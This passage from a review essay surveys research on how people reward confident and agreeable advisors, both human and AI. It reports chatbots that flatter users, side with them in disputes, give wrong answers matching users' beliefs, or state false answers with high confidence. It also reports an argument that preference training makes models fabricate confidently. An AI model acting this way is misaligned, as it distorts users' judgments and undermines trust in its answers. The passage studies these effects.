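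Reviewers guessed somewhat higher scores for people who had written the essay first, although in the laboratory the difference was not statistically significant. Soldà and colleagues estimate that, among people who could choose what to check, believing they had got one more question right raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.63 of a question. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing people's confidence, but writing the essay second might also, for example, have left people more tired or more aware of their mistakes. In the published abstract, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence that confidence made people more persuasive "suggestive".

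People who wrote the essay first also stated their beliefs after finishing it. They may have become more confident by thinking of reasons they had done well, instead of becoming confident beforehand in order to write a better essay. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this problem by asking people for their beliefs before they met the employers.

### Debaters who don't choose their side

In these experiments people persuaded others about their own ability, but advisors often have to argue for a product or a plan. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied people arguing for an assigned position at four international debating competitions. Tournament rules assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union. Debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare. Because they don't choose their side,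 any average difference between the two sides' beliefs after they prepare must come from the side they have to defend.

The researchers collected 4,854 surveys from 473 debaters on 19 motions. Just before the speeches began, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, such as the claim that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in Europe's passport-free travel area. Debaters also gave their side a higher probability of winning most of the other debates on the same motion. This measure excluded their own debate, so it showed how strong they thought their side's case was rather than how well they expected to speak.

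Each of these differences was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between two charities, one connected with the motion, and found only weak evidence that the assigned side affected the split. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that those studies may have used unusually divisive issues, or that journals may have been more likely to publish large effects.

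But the bias was hard to remove. It was about as large after an hour of hearing both sides as before the debate, even though debaters could list more arguments for their opponents afterward. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about the facts, but no less confidence in their side. At the two online competitions, the researchers also varied the prize for accurate beliefs between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the bias about facts. It seemed to reduce debaters' confidence in their side, but this could have been due to chance.

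Debaters partly persuaded themselves by putting more effort into arguments for their own side and then failing to allow for this imbalance when they judged the case. This could happen without any drive to deceive others. An advisor who spends a morning collecting reasons to buy a share will probably end up thinking more highly of it. She may be more convincing as a result, but that doesn't mean she became confident for that purpose.

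Belief may still have helped the debaters. Those who happened to draw a side closer to what they already believed received higher scores from the judges. This fits the idea that sincere speakers are more persuasive, although people may also know better arguments for positions they hold.

Van Zant's advisors only had to complete a sentence with a percentage, and their confidence fell once their answers were private. The debaters, however, had to build a case. Having to find reasons for a claim may be what leads people to believe their own public exaggerations. If so, an advisor is more likely to believe her exaggeration after preparing a sales presentation than after quoting a figure.

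### From present incentives to evolutionary origins

The experiments with private beliefs show that people can become more confident within minutes when they have to persuade someone. They provide weaker evidence that this confidence helps them. Even if both findings were certain, they would only describe how people respond to incentives now. An evolutionary explanation also has to account for how people came to respond this way.

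People could have learned to be overconfident. Children discover early that confident claims often get them what they want, and adults may keep the habit because clients and employers reward it. The capacity for self-deception could also be a side effect of something else, such as the tendency to remember arguments one has just rehearsed. Like the evolutionary explanation, either of these would predict that people paid to persuade an employer become more confident.

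The incentive to persuade also doesn't explain most of the overconfidence that these experiments found. Schwardmann and van der Weele's comparison group, which had nobody to persuade, overestimated their chances by 7.8 percentage points, and the prospect of meeting an employer added only 4.2 points. People might overrate themselves simply because thinking well of oneself is pleasant. Supporters of the evolutionary theory could answer that people spend so much of their lives persuading others that being generally overconfident would benefit them. That may be true, but an experiment that adds or removes the incentive for an hour can't test it.

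Evidence for an adaptation would have to be more specific. *Domains of deception* (2011), a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, recommends looking for psychological features that suit particular areas of life, such as finding a mate, forming alliances or competing for status. The theory also suggests that self-deception should increase when listeners are good at spotting lies, and decrease when false beliefs harm the person who holds them. The lie-detection sessions could not settle the first prediction. The debaters stayed biased about facts even when the prize was ten times as large, which counts somewhat against the second, although the prizes may have been too small to matter.

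Evolutionary success also depends on how many surviving descendants people with a trait leave, which none of these experiments measured. The closest evidence is about social rewards. Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident people gained status in groups, and Soldà and colleagues cite a study of 894 high-school boys in which those overconfident about their sporting ability became more popular over two school years. Status and popularity could plausibly have helped people find mates or allies in the past. To show that overconfidence evolved for this reason, researchers would also need evidence that differences in overconfidence are heritable, and that overconfident people left more descendants than equally able people who judged themselves accurately.

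The gains and losses from overconfidence may also have been different in the past. For most of human history people lived in small groups and knew one another for years, so they could often compare a person's claims with what she had done. Audiences tend to turn against confident advisors once they see clear mistakes, which would have limited the gains from exaggeration. On the other hand, fights over food or territory may have involved larger prizes than a €15 payment, and Johnson and Fowler's model predicts more overconfidence when the prize is large compared with what the contestants would lose by fighting. Nobody has measured these quantities for ancestral populations, so the model can show which conditions would favour overconfidence but not whether our ancestors lived in them.

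## Do people trust confident language models as they trust confident people?

People learn to read confidence mainly from other people, who often hesitate or run out of reasons when they know little about a subject. But language models can explain a wrong answer as fluently and in as much detail as a right one, so users who rely on the confidence heuristic may overrate them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own internal confidence, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They call the difference the calibration gap. If a model's average confidence were 60% and its users' were 80%, the gap would be 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and its users' confidence separate right answers from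 wrong ones. If AUROC, which measures this, were 0.75 for the model and 0.60 for the users, the gap would be 0.15.

Users tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Length may work much like a confident tone. Someone who can talk at length about a subject usually knows something about it, but a model can write a long explanation whether or not its answer is right.

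Steyvers and colleagues then adjusted the explanations to better reflect the models' internal confidence, which narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The narrower discrimination gap matters more, because cautious wording could narrow the calibration gap just by making users doubt every answer.

### Do hedges help users recognise wrong answers?

A few words can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced by "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Their percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, small differences between phrases mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 96%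 and 4%.

Zhou and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge in chat models' answers. The same wording lowered people's ratings of human advisors in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. A model that hedges this way may therefore lead users to dismiss an answer that is quite likely to be right.

In another 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues compared a model's confident responses with hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, but". *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that the hedges made users less confident and less likely to accept the answers.

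Whether this helps users depends on which answers they stop accepting. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and users accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If the model hedges on every answer and users then accept only 50%, they accept 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. They rely on the model less, but 70% of the answers they accept are still right. If the model instead hedges on 20 of its 30 wrong answers and only 10 of its right ones, and users accept 50% of the hedged answers and 90% of the rest, they accept 59 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Then 76% of the answers they accept are right.

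Poelitz and colleagues tested this difference with a puzzle in which a person tells an AI system which pieces to place. The person sees the target pattern but not the available pieces, so an instruction like "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked how they would respond to each of the system's moves. The system had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

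| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

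With only the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. With a precise description, they accepted right moves 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and adding well-placed hedges increased the difference to 37 points. More than half of the improvement therefore came from giving people a description they could compare with the instruction.

The well-placed hedges worked because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. A model in ordinary use has to rely on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's uncertainty, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. People accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged by mistake, compared with 87% among people who saw the same moves without a hedge. These hedges made the system sound much less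 confident but did not reliably help people tell its right moves from its wrong ones.

One reason is that the models could be confidently wrong. In separate tests, adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty. The models often switched to a wrong piece with almost as much confidence as they had in the right one, so people could not have spotted these mistakes from hedges based on that uncertainty. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, wording based on the models' confidence narrowed the discrimination gap, so that confidence must have contained some useful information.

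### Advisors that are always wrong

Users can also judge a model by its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether they do, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were hard enough that the students got only 49% right. The students then discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

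The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been especially unsure about. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students but gave them no feedback.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Each student's final conversation was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model persuaded students in that conversation, by its record in the first four.

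| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, confident of the answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model less persuasive. In the third experiment it was slightly more persuasive after being wrong every time, though chance could easily explain the difference between 38% and 48%. With feedback, people relied much less on a model that had been wrong. But feedback showing that a model had always been right left students vulnerable when it finally made a mistake. It persuaded two thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain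 of.

People noticed some of the errors even without feedback. In the second experiment, students rated the model that was always wrong as making mistakes more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but they followed both equally often. Sah and colleagues found a similar split between ratings and behaviour with human advisors.

Jones and colleagues varied how accurate the model was but not how confident it sounded. They told it to be as persuasive as possible in every group, and no group saw a hesitant version. The experiments show that people need feedback to adjust to a model's accuracy, but they bear only indirectly on the confidence heuristic. A model that was always wrong might have persuaded fewer people if it had sounded unsure, but these experiments can't test that.

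Another part of the third experiment suggests that a flat assertion is not enough to persuade most people. Some students had no conversation with the model and saw only the words "The correct answer is", followed by its choice. This message changed the final answer of 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The message contained no hedge, so the model's arguments, or the exchange itself, must have made the conversations more persuasive. But the instructions called the message a hint from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made students more wary of it.

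### Are language models more persuasive than people?

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 263 online participants took advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. All received feedback. They ended up agreeing with the model's assigned answer in 83% of conversations and with the human advisor's in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's original answer, and people may favour advisors who agree with them. But in first conversations that began with a disagreement, the model also persuaded more people (83%) than human advisors did (50%).

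This doesn't show that people preferred the model because it was a machine. The instructions called both kinds of advisor "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed afterwards that it was an AI system. The model also wrote longer messages (a median of 237 characters, compared with 56 for people) and used mathematics more often (in 59% of conversations, compared with 13%). The human advisors had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, often on questions they didn't understand. An expert who had chosen her own position might have done much better.

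Human advisors also gained little from a good record. On the final question, they persuaded 51% of people after being right every time and 45% after being right half the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. For GPT-5, the figures were 90% and 55%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Human advisors may also have been unable to explain even correct answers convincingly, so their partners gave them less credit for being right.

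### Confidence labels and known mistakes

Confidence shown separately from the answer is easier to study than tone. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to 5,151 American adults who used AI. The answer, which could be right or wrong, was about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most versions also included a label or sentence indicating high or low confidence, such as one that displayed "85%" or "30%". Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again.

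Before learning which answers were correct, participants rated answers labelled high-confidence slightly more accurate than those labelled low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5). They rated right answers above wrong ones by the same small margin (3.77 against 3.62), so the label influenced them about as much as whether the answer was correct. The labels by themselves did not help people spot errors, because high confidence raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

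People may not take "30%" to mean that an answer is probably wrong, which could explain why low confidence had surprisingly little effect. In interviews with eight young AI users, some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Someone who believes this has less reason to check it, so a label intended to help users judge an answer could make them less careful.

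After participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues report that high confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence in a right one. But these two cases differ in correctness as well as confidence, and correctness had by far the larger effect. The extra effect of combining high confidence with a wrong answer was statistically significant but tiny.

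To test the calibration hypothesis, we need to know whether a chatbot loses more trust when it is confidently wrong than when it is hesitantly wrong, and whether it ends up less trusted. High confidence had generally raised trust at the start, so trust could drop further when people learned of a mistake. A larger drop could have left them trusting the chatbot as much as people who had seen low confidence did. In Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisors, by contrast, confident advisors who were wrong ended up with lower ratings than the unsure ones.

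The weaker reaction to the chatbot may be due to the study's design. Participants saw one screenshot, made no decision based on it and lost nothing if it was wrong. In the interviews, people imagined reacting much more strongly. One said that after a confident error he would be "very mad" and would probably not use AI again.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which experienced trivia players had more at stake. Twenty-three players formed teams that chose AI teammates from 16 systems, and a wrong answer from an AI teammate could lose them points. Teams could "mute" a system to stop it answering for them, and the system's recent accuracy best predicted whether they did. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute it. This fits the calibration hypothesis, but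 the system's answer was so absurd that they might have muted it even if it had sounded unsure.

The players used feedback well but slowly. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active, although 73% of muting decisions came later than the best moment. The systems' confidence figures were much less useful on questions that players and AI teammates discussed. When teammates disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's reported confidence worked little better than chance. In one case, a system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence while another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

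### What changes when the advisor is a machine?

People clearly respond to confident wording from models and need feedback to discover poor advice, much as they do with human advisors. It is uncertain whether sounding sure helps a model more than it helps a person. None of these experiments made the cleanest comparison, which would give people the same answers with the same stated confidence, say that they came from either a person or a model, and then reveal the mistakes.

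People may find it harder to tell when a language model is arguing for a wrong answer than when a person is. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65% of people on the final question when defending the right answer, but only 33% when defending the wrong one. The figure fell to 26% when the advisors had earlier rejected the wrong answer themselves. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones. The gap was smaller for the model, though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, people's practice at catching weak or insincere arguments from one another protects them less against a fluent model.

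People who are already sure of a correct answer keep part of this protection. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a model's argument for a right answer than for a wrong one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, so they will often find a wrong answer about as convincing as a right one. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

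Users also bring beliefs about machines to the conversation. Older research on computer advice found that people sometimes trusted computers too little, especially after seeing them make mistakes, and sometimes too much. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants relied heavily on models from the first conversation and did so less only when feedback exposed errors. Warren and colleagues' participants trusted medical answers less than answers about gardening or physics. Sounding more certain may therefore add little trust when a user already trusts the model, but may add more when the model gives medical advice.

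A confident person also risks her own reputation, which is why Vullioud and colleagues treat confidence as a commitment. When a chatbot displays "85%", it is less clear who is making that commitment. The company behind it can lose customers, but the user may blame the model, the company or her own question. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment had similar trouble explaining bad advice. If their advisor had always been wrong before the final question, they thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to mislead them. Users who can't tell a mistake from deception may keep trusting a model they would stop using if they knew why it was wrong.

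## Do people also reward advisors for agreeing with them?

People who never learn whether an advisor was right can still compare the advice with their own opinion. If the two often match, they may conclude that the advisor is good at her job. Advisors would then have a reason to agree with their clients as well as to sound sure.

Pescetelli and Yeung argue that this way of judging advisors is often sensible. According to their "agreement-in-confidence" hypothesis, people who get no feedback learn whom to trust from how often an advisor agrees with them, giving more weight to cases when they were sure of their own answer. If a client is certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia and an advisor says it is Sydney, he can conclude that she is wrong. If he was guessing, he learns little about her from the disagreement.

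### Why agreement usually tracks accuracy

Suppose a judge answers questions with two options and is right 70% of the time. An independent advisor, whose mistakes have nothing to do with his, agrees with him when both are right and when both are wrong. If *a* is the judge's accuracy and *b* is the advisor's, then

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose a judge answers two-choice questions, is right 70% of the time, and makes errors independently of his advisors. An advisor who is right 80% of the time agrees with him on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, so the judge can rank the two correctly without seeing the correct answers.

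He can do this faster if he takes his own confidence into account. Suppose he feels sure about half of the questions and gets 90% of those right, while he guesses on the other half and gets 50% right.

| Advisor | Right | Agrees, all questions | Agrees when the judge is sure | Agrees when the judge is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, better | 80% | 62% | 74% | 50% |
| Independent, worse | 60% | 54% | 58% | 50% |
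| Copies the judge | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the judge is guessing, both independent advisors agree with him half the time, so he learns nothing about them. They differ in how often they agree with him only on the questions on which he is sure, where the difference is 16 points instead of 8.

Ranking advisors by how often they agree with the judge fails when one of them copies him. If he is right 70% of the time, so is she, but she ranks above an advisor who is right 80% of the time because she always agrees with him. Her advice is also useless to him, because he already has her answers. An advisor who reads the same newspapers as the judge and makes the same mistakes will also agree with him too often, even if she doesn't copy him.

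A judge who knew he was right 70% of the time could detect an advisor who copied his answers. Even a perfect independent advisor would agree with him on only 70% of questions, so if an advisor agrees much more often than that, her errors must be linked to his. But if he wrongly believes that he is right 95% of the time, an advisor who agrees with him on 95% of questions will look perfect. Overconfident judges are therefore more easily satisfied by advisors who agree with them and less likely to heed warnings that they are wrong.

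### What people do without feedback

In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard advice from four advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she said "I'm sure", while the other was right no more often when sure than when unsure. (This is a difference in what the opening section called discrimination, though Pescetelli and Yeung call it calibration.) All four said "I'm sure" equally often, so nobody could prefer an advisor just for sounding surer on average.

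People trusted the accurate advisors more and moved further towards their advice, and did the same for advisors whose confidence was informative. Feedback made no significant difference. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and when the group without feedback was analysed alone, the difference in its trust ratings narrowly missed significance. Still, people seem able to learn something about an advisor without being told the right answer, provided her errors are independent of theirs.

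The second experiment removed that independence. Another 46 people met four advisors, who were right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. One advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. This advisor agreed slightly more often when participants were wrong (83%) than when they were right (79%), so the advisor's agreement should have made participants less sure of their answers.

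Without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on how often an advisor agreed with them, not on how often the advisor was right. Accuracy did affect how far they moved towards an advisor's advice, but agreement affected it more. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on both trust ratings and movement towards advice, but people still favoured advisors who agreed with them over equally accurate ones who agreed less.

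In the third experiment, which had 48 participants after exclusions, all the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. One tended to support people's correct answers when people were already sure of them, another when people were unsure, and a third equally often in both cases. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the advisor who supported answers they were already sure of. With feedback, they preferred the one who supported them when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

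The hypothesis correctly predicted which advisor the group without feedback would prefer, but not the whole ranking. It implied that the advisor who supported unsure answers would come last, but she did not, and the difference between her and the favourite was not statistically significant. If the main result holds, an advisor who wants to be trusted should agree with her client's firmest opinions and disagree only on questions where he has no strong view.

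### Forecasts that clients don't want to hear

An advisor can disappoint clients' hopes without contradicting their opinions. In *Examining the trade‐off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, Stavrova and Evans (2019) tested whether confidence still helps an advisor who brings bad news. In their first experiment, 144 people imagined owning a small clothing business and compared two analysts, one 80% certain of his sales forecast and the other 76% certain. For some participants, the more certain analyst predicted 5% growth and the other predicted 1%. For others, the forecasts were reversed.

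In two further experiments, some participants played the analyst and guessed how clients would react. The table shows whom clients would hire again, or whom analysts expected them to hire, on a scale from 1 to 9. Scores above 5 mean a preference for the analyst who gave the more confident forecast.

| Experiment | Who answered | Confident forecast is better news | Confident forecast is worse news |
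|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clients | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Analysts | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Clients | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | Analysts | 7.9 | 5.7 |

Bad news cancelled the advantage of confidence in the first experiment, where 5.4 was not significantly above the midpoint of the scale. In the third, which had 462 participants, clients preferred the more confident analyst whatever he predicted. The results may differ because of how far apart the analysts were. In the first experiment, they were only four points apart in confidence, but one predicted five times as much growth as the other. In the third, they gave the company an 80% or 60% chance of meeting its sales target and were 80% or 60% certain of that figure, so both gaps were 20 points. Clients may accept bad news only from an advisor who is much more confident than his rival.

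The third experiment also has a weakness. It is hard to know what it means to be 80% certain that a company has a 60% chance of success, and some participants seem to have mixed up the two figures. Of the 33 people who failed a question about which forecast was 80% certain, 28 were in the version where the more confident forecast was the less favorable one.

In both experiments with clients, they found the confident analyst less warm when he brought the worse news, but in the third experiment they would still have hired him. The analysts overestimated how much bad news would harm them, and in the second experiment they became much less willing to use the more reliable method when it gave a gloomier result. Advisors may therefore give up accuracy to please clients who would have accepted the truth. However, all three experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and people may be more tolerant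 of bad news about an imaginary business than about their own.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Jones and colleagues found that flattery was correlated with success when language models tried to persuade students, but this doesn't show that the flattery persuaded anyone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that took their side or opposed them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI model's reply that either defended them or agreed with the Reddit users.

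In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on roughly seven-point scales, when the model took their side.

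| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People rewarded the model for taking their side, though the gain in trust was only about half a point. The model had a larger effect on how they judged themselves. They mentioned its objectivity or fairness about as often when it had defended them as when it had criticised them, so they did not seem to notice its bias in their favour.

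The design compares approval with disapproval and has no neutral model, so people may have rewarded the friendly model, punished the hostile one or done both. Some of the punishment could have been deserved, because in the conversations about real conflicts the hostile model had to condemn everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem, since Reddit users had agreed on who was at fault.

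Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title in *Science*, adding an experiment on 801 people. An AI model wrote all the replies, but half the participants were told that their reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI system. The label did not significantly change how much a supportive reply convinced people that they were right or discouraged them from making amends. Support had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective, whichever label they saw.

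*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control. The chatbot validated their views, challenged them or followed no special instructions, while a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare and used GPT-5, and the third added models from Anthropic and Google.

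People preferred the chatbots that validated their views, and chose to talk to them over the ones that challenged them. After a short conversation with a validating chatbot, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is a form of overplacement. Their greater certainty is harder to classify, because opinions about gun control can't be checked against correct answers to show how much certainty is warranted. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

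In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts and others merely agreed or disagreed, which separated the effects of information from those of validation. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. So a chatbot could make its users more certain without complimenting them, just by selecting facts that support their views.

Together with Pescetelli and Yeung's account, this result suggests a feedback loop that nobody has yet tested. When an advisor agrees with a client, the client becomes surer of his opinion. The surer he is, the more credit he gives advisors who share that opinion and the less he gives those who don't.

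### When does agreement look insincere?

Agreement can also make people suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. It then either argued for the person's side or kept presenting both sides, either with warm compliments or in a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

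| Tone | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary and more authentic when it was neutral. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowers trust when it comes with praise and raises it when it doesn't. This is worrying because neutral agreement is harder to recognise as flattery.

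However, the evidence for lower trust is indirect. Sun and Wang did not vary authenticity separately, and other effects in the same experiment pointed toward higher trust. People felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot took their side, which was associated with greater confidence in its competence. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a human presence, which was also associated with greater trust. People rated the complimentary chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), so the experiment may not show how people react to heavy flattery.

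Sun and Wang's results differ from Cheng and colleagues' partly because Sun and Wang compared agreement with a balanced discussion, which few people would take as an attack. Their participants could also see the chatbot abandon its balanced position as soon as a participant gave an opinion, a clue that users don't get when a model agrees from the start.

People also react badly when a model agrees with them about something plainly false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people used a language model to complete a task, and some of them had a model that gave wrong answers matching what they seemed to believe. These participants relied on the model 58% of the time and afterwards reported trusting it less, while trust rose among those who used an ordinary model. However, people can check a factual answer in a way they can't check whether they were right to argue with their sister.

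### Are people just as agreeable?

Human advisors also tell people what they want to hear, so a fair test has to compare them with models in the same situation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that Cheng and colleagues' figures for how much people agree came mostly from Reddit, where users expect an argument. For one comparison, Cheng and colleagues selected disputes in which Reddit users had ruled against the writer, so the figure for people could only be 0%. The 11 models sided with the writer in 51% of these disputes.

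Maier and colleagues made a more equal comparison with 572 participants. Those making decisions could win £97 in a lottery and chose how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of advisor they had, but only 64% of those who sought advice from a person believed they were talking to one.

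Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (*d* = 0.92) and more sycophantic (*d* = 0.63), meaning that it agreed with their first plan and reassured them about it. An analysis of the conversations also found that the model supported the participant's plan more often (87% of conversations) than the human advisors did (47%). Both rarely challenged it openly.

People may have trusted the model for reasons other than its agreeableness. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for human advisors, and it more often gave facts and reasons. Participants who found their advisor more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, whether it was a person or a model. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that participants did not hold agreement against an advisor.

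Despite the extra trust, average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the model (£25.80), people who talked to a person (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40). One reason may be that both kinds of advisor recommended similar amounts, about £36 when they named a figure. When the researchers simply asked the model what to give, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. An advisor who recommends roughly what a client already had in mind can earn the client's trust without changing the decision.

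### When confidence and agreement conflict

None of these studies directly compares a hesitant advisor who agrees with a client to a confident one who disagrees. Stavrova and Evans come closest, but they set confidence against what clients hoped for rather than what they believed. Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment included hesitant advisors who agreed and confident ones who disagreed, but it was designed to compare accurate and inaccurate advisors. The chatbot experiments varied agreement but not how sure the chatbot sounded.

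Whether clients reward advisors for agreeing with them probably depends on how sure the clients are. Suppose half of all confident advisors are good, meaning they are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right half of the time. A client who is 90% sure of his answer meets a confident advisor who disagrees. By Bayes' rule, he should lower the chance that she is good from 50% to 26%, and he should keep his answer, which still has a 79% chance of being right. If he had been only 60% sure, the chance that she is good would fall only to 46%, and he should switch to her answer.

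Clients will therefore probably favor a confident advisor when they have no firm opinion, and one who agrees with them when they do. Overconfident clients will reject good advisors too readily, and an advisor who agreed with them may have helped make them overconfident. Feedback will probably help a confident advisor who is right, since it made accuracy matter more in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment. But even in that experiment, people still gave advisors some credit for uninformative agreement.

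## Does training on human preferences make language models overconfident?

If raters use the confidence heuristic, preference training may teach language models to sound surer than they should. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) goes further, arguing that confident fabrication is a built-in result of preference training because raters mark down responses that admit ignorance. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may still tell a user that a package will arrive within three to five business days.

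DeVilling collected no data for his philosophical argument, but other researchers have tested parts of it. For the claim to hold, raters must prefer confident responses, reward models must learn this preference from them, and training must pass it on to the language model. The evidence is strongest for reward models and weaker for the trained language models that people use.

### What do raters prefer?

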